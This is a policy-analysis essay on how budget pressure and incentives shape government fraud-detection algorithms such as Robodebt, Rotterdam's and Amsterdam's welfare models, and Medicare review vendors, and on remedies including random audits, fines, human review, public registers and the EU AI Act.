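Published code reveals less about motive when it has no comments explaining the designers' choices. The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a learned model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to choose which of its 30,000 or so welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. On average, about 1,000 people a year were at the top of the model's list. Lighthouse Reports (2023) obtained the model and found 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' subjective assessments. Journalists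 could test how each input changed a person's score, which no inquiry into Robodebt needed to do. But the list of inputs doesn't show whether the city included language skills out of prejudice, because they improved accuracy in testing or because they were already in the database.

Critics compare a newer Australian system to Robodebt. Since November 2025, an algorithm has determined how much government-funded support many older people can get at home. An assessor asks standard questions and enters the answers, and a fixed procedure places the person in one of eight main funding levels, worth between about A$11,000 and A$78,000 a year. Assessors can't overrule the result, even if they think the person needs more.

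The lack of an override is a good reason to worry about unusual cases, but it is little evidence of motive. A government might forbid overrides to limit spending, because assessors tend to be generous, or to ensure equal treatment, because some assessors are generous and others strict. These motives would leave different evidence. If the aim was to limit spending, officials would probably have chosen the cut-offs between levels to fit a budget, and they would change them when costs rose even if older people's needs had not changed. The harm from giving people too little help would be harder to see than Robodebt's, because the people affected don't receive a bill.

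### Testing the incentive explanation

These cases differ a lot in how well the evidence supports an explanation based on incentives.

| System | Kind of system | Main pressure on officials | Evidence that the pressure shaped the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Fixed rule | Savings already promised in the budget | Strong: the savings depended on averaging |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Learned model, plus investigations by hand | A fraud target and fraud work that had to pay for itself | Moderate: an inquiry blames incentives, but puts legislation first |
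| Michigan unemployment benefits | Fixed rules | Penalties paid into the agency's fund, and staff cuts | Weak: the money is well documented, the motive is not |
| ICE detention tool | Scoring rules | A presidential order | Strong, but for political instruction |
| Veterans' contracts | Language model with written instructions | A 30-day deadline and a unit created to cut costs | Fairly strong: the instructions were corrected in one direction |
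| Australian aged care | Fixed procedure | A limited budget | Little so far |

Legal error is the strongest alternative to bureaucratic incentives as an explanation for Robodebt, but it explains how the scheme began much better than why it lasted. The designers misread the law, some of them honestly. Lawyers pointed out the error before cabinet approved the scheme, and a tribunal did so again in 2017. If the error had been the only cause, the scheme should have ended or changed once it was pointed out, but it continued for more than two years after the tribunal's decision. In the Dutch case, the problem was largely the law itself, as officials and judges then read it, and an agency with ideal incentives might still have ruined some families by applying it.

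Poor skills clearly made all of this worse. Robodebt's online system sometimes deleted income people had already declared, and it counted earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name. But incompetence alone should produce mistakes in both directions, and these systems rarely gave people money by accident. That pattern could reflect their design, since a tool built only to find overpayments can only make mistakes of that kind. Incompetence still wouldn't explain why the agency built nothing to find underpayments, and budget savings are an obvious explanation.

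The available data provide a less sinister explanation for income averaging. Australian employers reported income to the tax office by the year, and Michigan's reported it by the quarter, while both benefit systems needed figures for much shorter periods. Most people would try averaging first with such data. Two agencies on different continents apparently chose this same bad shortcut, which suggests that it came from how the records were kept as much as from any wish for false debts. It also fits Wilson's view that agencies work with what they can observe. The incentive matters more at the next step, when the agencies could have paid staff to get payslips from employers, as Australian compliance officers used to do.

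Political instruction explains the detention tool better than any theory of what bureaucrats want, but it explains Robodebt less well. Robodebt continued under several ministers in both departments, as one would expect if the promised savings sustained it rather than one minister's wishes. This evidence is limited because all of those ministers served in governments of the same coalition. The distinction between politics and incentives is also somewhat artificial, since delivering what ministers want is one of the main things officials are rewarded for.

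Public demand for toughness was real in both countries. In 2013, Dutch members of parliament demanded stricter checks after an outcry over a gang that had brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits. In Australia, the evidence before the Royal Commission was that welfare fraud was tiny, but ministers had given a different impression for years, so they had helped to create the demand they were answering. Public opinion also can't easily explain why the Australian government attacked its critics in the media in early 2017 instead of stopping. By then newspapers were full of stories about people with false debts, and a government that simply followed the public mood would have had good reason to stop.

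The ANU research allows a comparison within Australia before and after 2016. If agencies had faced yearly demands for savings for about thirty years, those demands alone can't explain why the disaster happened in 2016. Before then, the pressure led to more checks, but a compliance officer still had to look at each file. In 2016 the department automated the entire process, from the calculation to the debt notice, and left people to prove they did not owe the money. According to the ANU summary, the institutions did not make Robodebt inevitable. It probably required budget pressure, automation and officials who were willing to keep quiet about the law.

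### Inquiries study only failures

Governments set up royal commissions to investigate fraud systems that went wrong, not ones that worked well. It is therefore risky to infer from inquiries how often incentives lead to harm, even if every inquiry is right about its own case.

Suppose that 100 agencies buy fraud-detection systems and ten of the systems end in scandal. Inquiries examine all ten and find that eight of the agencies were under pressure to meet a savings target. How strongly this counts against savings targets depends on how many of the other 90 agencies had them too.

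| | Agencies with a savings target | Scandals among them | Agencies without a target | Scandals among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets make no difference | 80 | 8 (10%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Targets make scandals six times as likely | 40 | 8 (20%) | 60 | 2 (3.3%) |

The inquiry reports would be identical in both situations. The first is a real possibility, since nearly every government agency is under some pressure to save money. Even in the second, four out of five agencies with a target avoid a scandal.

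Inquiries are better at tracing causes and effects within a single case. The Robodebt documents show officials removing the word "averaging" from a proposal after lawyers had objected to it, which is informative even if many other agencies behaved well. An inquiry can show that pressure to save money can produce a harmful objective, but it can't show how often this happens.

The selection also affects which harms come to light. People charged with a false debt get a letter stating the amount, so they know something has happened and can find each other. Patients who missed out on extra care because software predicted costs instead of illness never received such a letter. Researchers discovered that problem and the racial gap in tax audits. Inquiries will therefore tend to find systems that take too much from people and miss those that offer too little, even where the same budget pressure produced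 both.

Testimony may exaggerate the part that pressure played, because an official who says "we were all under enormous pressure" sounds better than one who admits to not having read the law. Politics can also influence an inquiry. Australia's Royal Commission began after a change of government, and the new ministers had little to lose from a harsh report on their predecessors. The Dutch parliament's first conclusion is more credible because it criticised legislation that parliament itself had passed. Documents written before anyone expected an inquiry are the best protection against both problems.

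Studying systems that have not caused a scandal would help, but it is hard to get access to them. Rotterdam let outsiders examine its model in far more detail than most governments allow, and got a lot of bad publicity as a result. Other cities may have better or worse systems that no outsider has been able to test.

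## Which remedies bring objectives closer to citizens' interests

Royal commissions and lawsuits mostly come after the damage is done. Reformers have proposed several safeguards that could work earlier, but the people who would have to introduce them are often those whose incentives produced the bad objective. An agency that doesn't want a safeguard can also adopt an ineffective version of it.

### Random audits

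A random audit can show whether a proxy still tracks its goal. Suppose the housing agency randomly selects 400 of its recorded overpayments each year and has independent staff work out what each tenant should have received. It does the first audit before the vendor's pay depends on recorded overpayments and the second a year after that change.

| | Before | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayments the agency records | 10,000 | 12,000 |
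| Real overpayments among the 400 checked | 240 (60%) | 160 (40%) |
| Estimated real overpayments | 6,000 | 4,800 |

The agency's own figure rises by 20% while the number of real overpayments falls by 20%. With 400 cases in each sample, each percentage is accurate to within about five points, so the drop is very unlikely to be due to chance. At $100 a check, each sample costs $40,000.

The agency would also need to check a sample of the claims it refused and a sample of those it didn't flag. The second sample would show how much fraud it misses, but has to be larger because fraud is rarer among unflagged claims. If 2% of them are fraudulent, 400 checks would find only about eight cases.

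There is good evidence that random audits reveal problems. Researchers could show how the IRS's goal affected Black taxpayers only because the agency audits some returns at random. It's less clear that agencies act on what they learn. Australian officials went ahead with Robodebt despite their own 2014 analysis of averaged debts.

Agencies also have an incentive to manipulate an audit once money depends on it. State employees carry out the first round of the random checks behind the SNAP error rate, and states with low rates used to earn bonuses. In 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle federal allegations that they had biased their error rates downwards. The penalties that begin in October 2027 are far larger than those bonuses, so states will have a stronger incentive to understate their errors.

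An agency can also undermine an audit less visibly, by giving the auditors its own definitions. If the auditors also treat an unanswered letter as proof of an overpayment, they will find that the housing agency is nearly always right. The agency would find it much harder to influence the result this way if a national audit office drew the sample and decided what counts as an error.

### Unpredictable measures and visits in person

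Bevan and Hood documented how English hospitals and ambulance trusts gamed their targets, and proposed making the targets less predictable. They argue that a government almost invites managers to game a target when it specifies in advance exactly what it will measure. It could instead publish the procedure beforehand and the details afterwards. They compare this to speed cameras. Drivers may know where the cameras are, but not which are switched on or what speed sets them off.

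Suppose an eye clinic can move appointments from follow-up patients to new ones. This raises its score for new patients by 10 points and lowers its score for follow-ups by 15. If only the score for new patients counts, the manager gains 10 points by moving appointments. If the government will toss a coin at the end of the year to decide which score counts, the manager expects to lose 2.5 points and has no reason to move them.

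The housing agency could use a lottery like this to set its vendor's bonus. After the year ends, it could draw one measure from a published list, such as the share of accusations that survive appeal or the number of underpaid tenants the tool found. Because the vendor wouldn't know in advance which measure would count, it would have to build a tool that did reasonably well on all of them. But a lottery protects only measurable outcomes, and the vendor will probably charge more to take the risk. The secrecy must also be limited to the agency's dealings with the vendor, because claimants are entitled to know the rules that decide their benefits.

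Bevan and Hood's other proposal was to check the data. They described an "audit hole", in which inspectors examined almost everything about English hospitals except the figures behind their ratings. They wanted regular audits of those figures and random in-person visits, partly because staff talk to visitors. They cited an observation that nursing home inspectors in the United States and Australia rarely leave without a useful tip-off from an employee.

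Bevan and Hood also doubted that statistics could catch a determined offender who knew the thresholds. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, killed at least 215 patients between 1975 and 1998. Statistical monitoring of deaths, applied to the historical data, would have identified him in 1988. But they thought that if such monitoring had been running openly, he would have kept the number of deaths below the threshold.

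A visitor to the housing agency could ask caseworkers what happens to them when they clear a flag, information that no database records. Visits are less useful where a computer does everything, because fewer employees can tell the visitor that something is wrong.

Nobody has properly tested these proposals. Bevan and Hood based their case for them on Soviet history and on how institutions generally behave, and expected them to reduce gaming but not end it. At the time, the English system was moving in the opposite direction, towards self-assessment and data that inspectors could collect from their desks.

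### Fines and compensation for wrongful decisions

When a refusal is overturned, a WISeR vendor normally loses its payment for that refusal but pays no fine. Suppose the vendor earns $2,375 for each refusal that stands, half of all refusals are wrong, and doctors or patients successfully appeal a tenth of the wrong ones. Of every 100 refusals, 5 are overturned and the vendor earns $225,625 from the other 95. To cancel that income, the fine for each overturned refusal would have to be $45,125, or 19 times the payment.

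If an independent re-review caught half of the wrong refusals, 25 of all the refusals would fail and 75 would stand. The vendor would earn $178,125, and the break-even fine would fall to $7,125.

The fine in effect sets how sure a vendor must be that refusing a request is right before it gains from doing so. At either break-even level, ignoring its other costs, the vendor must be more than 50% sure. The public may want more certainty than that before a patient goes without treatment.

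| How wrong refusals come to light | Fine needed for 50% certainty | Fine needed for 75% certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals catch a tenth of them | $45,125 | $92,625 |
| Re-review catches half of them | $7,125 | $16,625 |

A careful vendor, with only one wrong refusal in ten, would still earn $1,900 per refusal on average under either 50% arrangement. With re-review, though, it would pay a modest fine for 5 refusals in every 100 instead of a huge one for 1 in 100. The smaller fines are easier to plan for and less likely to bankrupt the vendor or be fought in court.

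Fines that depend on appeals can backfire. Each successful appeal now costs the vendor $47,500 in fines and lost pay, so it has a much stronger reason to send vague refusal letters and make appealing tedious. Random re-reviews avoid this problem because the vendor can't discourage them. It could still avoid the fines by approving every doubtful request, but Medicare would then go back to paying for useless operations. The re-reviewers would therefore have to check approvals as well, and the vendor would need to face some penalty for those that were plainly wrong.

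The same idea could work on an agency. If the housing agency had to pay $800 to each honest tenant it suspended, its calculation would match the public's, and its threshold would rise from 3.3% to 23.7% without anyone changing the model. If only one wronged tenant in ten managed to claim, the payment would need to be $8,000 for the same effect.

There is little evidence on how agencies respond to charges against their own budgets, because compensation tends to come long after the decision and from a different budget. The Australian government promised savings from Robodebt in 2015, and the Federal Court approved the latest settlement in 2026. A manager choosing a threshold would take far more notice of a charge against their own office's current budget.

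### Human review

Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a "human in the loop" is becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States. Michigan's lower error rate where an employee took part gives this safeguard some support.

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. People are mostly unable to notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, as the policies require. The policies also make it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm, because officials can point to the person who checks it. If the system does harm, frontline staff take the blame while the agency and its vendor avoid it.

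Experiments on how people use algorithmic advice have had less uniform results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) ran three studies in the Netherlands. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

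In the second study, people followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern did not appear in the third study, which used civil servants and took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade. All three studies used hypothetical cases, and the participants had no quota to meet.

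Reviewers who follow a fair model's advice selectively could produce unfair outcomes that a test of the model alone would not detect. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 people in each of two ethnic groups, and reviewers clear 40 of them in one group and 20 in the other. The model would pass a test for equal treatment, but 60 people in the first group and 80 in the second would face an undeserved investigation.

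Boston's restaurant inspectors often ignored the ranking, which is the opposite of the problem that worries Green. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) compares three ways of choosing restaurants to inspect, based on two months of work with the city in 2016. The three methods were the inspectors' own rankings, the average number of past violations, and a machine-learning model that also used Yelp reviews. Each inspector received a single list of the top fifteen restaurants from each method, in random order. The city weights violations by severity, from 1 point for problems such as a building defect to 5 for a serious risk of food poisoning.

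| Who ranked the restaurants | Average weighted violations per inspection | Share of top-ranked restaurants inspected |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 8.2 | 61% |
| Average of past violations | 12.2 | 32% |
| Machine-learning model | 12.7 | 31% |

At these rates, inspectors would find about 500 points of violations for every 100 restaurants they ranked highly themselves, but only about 390 for every 100 that the machine-learning model ranked highly, even though each inspection of the model's choices found over 50% more. The simple average did almost as well as the model, much as it did for workplace inspections.

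The inspectors may have been right to resist. Glaeser and colleagues point out that inspectors may care about things that the violation count omits, such as fairness, and both algorithms were more likely than the inspectors to pick restaurants serving ethnic cuisine. However, the later published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), concludes that inspectors overrode the recommendations partly to serve other goals but did not improve outcomes by doing so. The researchers also interviewed people at 55 inspection departments, all of which left inspectors considerable authority to decide.

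Which cases staff override matters more than how often they override the system. Suppose 60 of 100 suspended claims are fraudulent, and clearing an honest claimant prevents an $800 loss while clearing a fraudster costs $3,000. A reviewer who clears ten claims at random will clear about four honest people and about six fraudsters, for a net loss of about $14,800. A reviewer with time to look for hospital letters and clerical errors might clear 20 honest people and two fraudsters, for a net gain of $10,000.

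An agency can easily make review meaningless by allowing only two minutes for each file, or by requiring a written justification for clearing a flag but not for confirming it. An agency that wanted real review would make both choices take equal work, then audit a random sample of each reviewer's decisions.

Green proposes moving the burden from the reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. For Robodebt, this might have forced officials to publish their own analysis of debts calculated from averaged income before they sent the first letter. But many agencies would present a flattering pilot, and few members of the public would read a validation study, so the outcome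 would depend heavily on who could reject a proposal.

### Public registers

A public register can at least show outsiders which systems exist. In November 2025, Canada published its first federal AI register, which lists 409 systems. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, examined every entry. They found that 86% of the systems are for government employees to use, and that the descriptions focus on benefits such as "reducing workload" and "managing backlogs". About a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses. Few explain how employees should interpret the output or what training they receive, and many don't mention that the system could be wrong.

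One entry covers a name-matching tool that border officers use to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, yet the entry has almost no information on how officers review its flags. A reader can't tell whether a flag is a hint or automatically sends the traveller to be searched.

Some systems are missing from the register, at least by name. Canada's immigration department processes visa and permit applications with a tool called Chinook, which lawyers and researchers have raised concerns about for years. Das and colleagues could not find it in the register. They note that it might be listed under another name, but someone refused a visa would have no way to know that. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations have any entry.

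Canada also requires departments to complete and publish an impact assessment for automated decisions. Das and colleagues cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated tools had a publicly available assessment.

Das and colleagues studied what departments wrote and did not examine the systems themselves, so a department may have excellent training that it didn't think to mention. Even a register with little detail helps journalists and researchers work out what to ask for. The people who sent records requests to 42 American agencies had to start without one.

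The UK's transparency records provide more useful information. Public bodies fill in a standard template explaining why they use a tool, how it fits into the decision and what human review there is. The government made the records compulsory for central departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025. Public bodies can also leave out details that would help people to cheat, and a fraud team will be tempted to withhold its label and threshold for that reason.

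The housing agency could truthfully write that its tool "uses machine learning to help officers prioritise claims". A more useful entry would explain that the tool predicts whether an investigator will record an overpayment, that 60% of the recorded overpayments checked in the last random audit were wrong, and that the vendor earns more when the agency records more overpayments. The agency has a reason to prefer the first version, because the second, though of little use to a fraudster, would help a tenant's lawyer a great deal.

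### Legal limits

A court can stop a system, as the District Court of The Hague did in 2020 with SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. SyRI combined records from several public bodies to pick out addresses where someone might be committing fraud. The government refused to reveal how the system's risk model worked. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but ruled that the legislation did not strike a fair balance between that aim and people's privacy, partly because nobody outside the government could check the model.

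The ruling limited how the state could pursue its objective but did not change the objective. A transparent system with strong privacy safeguards could still have ranked addresses by suspected fraud and ignored families who received too little. The government did not appeal, but parliament later passed a broader law, which critics had nicknamed "Super SyRI", on sharing data between public bodies and companies.

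The European Union's AI Act takes a more general approach. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including helping public authorities decide who gets essential benefits. Providers of these systems have to manage risks, check the quality of the data and allow for human oversight, and public authorities must assess the effect on people's rights. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them to December 2, 2027. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) partly attributes the delay to difficulties with technical standards.

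A high-risk system already in use before December 2027 is normally exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. An agency that starts using a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for two years and eight months before the duties apply.

This gives agencies a reason to buy early and then leave the system unchanged. Suppose the housing agency learns in 2028 that its label counts clerical errors as fraud. If retraining the model on appeal results counts as a significant change in design, the agency would face the full set of duties at once, but it could wait until 2030 if it kept the bad label. The timetable therefore discourages the correction, though the agency might still make it.

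Agencies could also avoid the Act by using simpler software, because the Act does not cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging and the fixed rules that Dutch officials used to profile students would probably have fallen outside it. Providers can also claim an exemption for a system on the high-risk list by arguing that it does not pose a significant risk. They must still register the system, but the 2026 changes shortened what they have to enter in the public database. National authorities can ask to see the full reasoning. A system that profiles individuals can't use this exemption, so most fraud-scoring models should remain covered.

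The Act requires human oversight, so Green's criticisms apply to that requirement too. But an agency that has to document its data and assess the effect on people's rights will find it harder to claim later that nobody knew what the label was, because investigators could read records written before anyone expected a scandal.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to do nearly everything that critics of welfare algorithms recommend. Its Smart Check model was meant to pick out welfare applications that deserved a closer look. Lighthouse Reports investigated the project with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The model used 15 applicant characteristics and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, hired outside experts to review it, and consulted a council that represents welfare recipients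 and their advocates.

Early tests showed that the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others, even though nationality wasn't one of its inputs. The developers largely removed the gap by giving some training cases more weight. In 2023 the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications over three months. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than others, and women more often than men. The model was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. The city dropped it that November, after spending about €500,000.

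The fairness goal seems to have failed because of how the developers pursued it, rather than because fairness goals don't work. They adjusted the model until it looked fair on records of past investigations, but new applicants apparently differed from the people in those records. The adjustment also left the objective unchanged, so the model was still designed only to find applications that deserved suspicion. In the tax audit simulations, changing what the model predicted improved fairness much more than requiring similar error rates while keeping a poor label.

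The council of welfare recipients objected to the project itself, not just to its error rates, but the city went ahead with the trial. Officials had already chosen the goal when they invited the public to comment. An agency that wanted to neutralise public participation would do much the same, by asking residents which inputs seem fair but never whether the tool should look for fraud or for unclaimed benefits. If the city had consulted the council before choosing the goal, it might have built a different tool or saved its money.

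Measurement may have influenced Amsterdam's decision to stop more than participation did. Officials had agreed to test the model on live cases and compare it with caseworkers, so they learned that it didn't work before it affected everybody. The test succeeded in that it led the city to stop, but this left caseworkers choosing whom to investigate, and they can be biased too. Stopping also brought the city bad publicity, which may lead other cities to test less or publish less.

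### Who would adopt these remedies

The theories of bureaucracy suggest who would welcome each remedy and who would resist it.

| Remedy | Who has a reason to want it | Who has a reason to resist it |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Whoever pays for the programme without running it | Agencies whose reported savings might shrink |
| Unpredictable measures and visits | Auditors, and new ministers who can blame old figures on their predecessors | Managers, and ministers who have already announced the figures |
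| Fines with independent re-review | Hospitals, doctors and claimants' groups | Vendors, and agencies that take credit for the savings |
| Human review | Agencies that want someone else to blame | Finance officials, if the reviewers cost much |
| Public registers | Governments that want to look open | Fraud units and vendors |
| Legal limits | Courts, advocacy groups and opposition parties | Ministers who have promised savings |
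| Public participation in choosing the goal | Officials who need public support for a risky project | Officials with a deadline |

Human review and registers seem to spread most easily, and they are the remedies an agency can adopt without changing the label, the threshold or the vendor's pay. Random audits and fines threaten the figures that officials and vendors depend on, so somebody outside the agency usually has to impose them.

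The federal government is one such outsider. It pays for most food aid and has required random audits for decades because it doesn't trust the states to be careful with its money. A housing ministry that funded a local agency would be in the same position. It would want to know about overpayments but would have less reason to ask about tenants who were wrongly turned away. SNAP's error rate likewise leaves out applicants who were wrongly refused. An audit reflects the interests of whoever orders it, so claimants would need an ombudsman or a legislature to insist on checking refusals as well.

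Officials who believe in their work may also support random audits, but they would do so more readily if bad results led to better labels rather than budget cuts. An agency that loses money whenever it reports its own mistakes will soon stop looking for them.

Fear of blame can also help temporarily. After the childcare benefits scandal, Dutch politicians probably had more to fear from a biased model than from undetected fraud, which made it easier for Amsterdam to abandon Smart Check. A government that wants lasting change could use such a period to put random audits and re-review into law, before another newspaper story about benefit fraud makes politicians more afraid of missing it.
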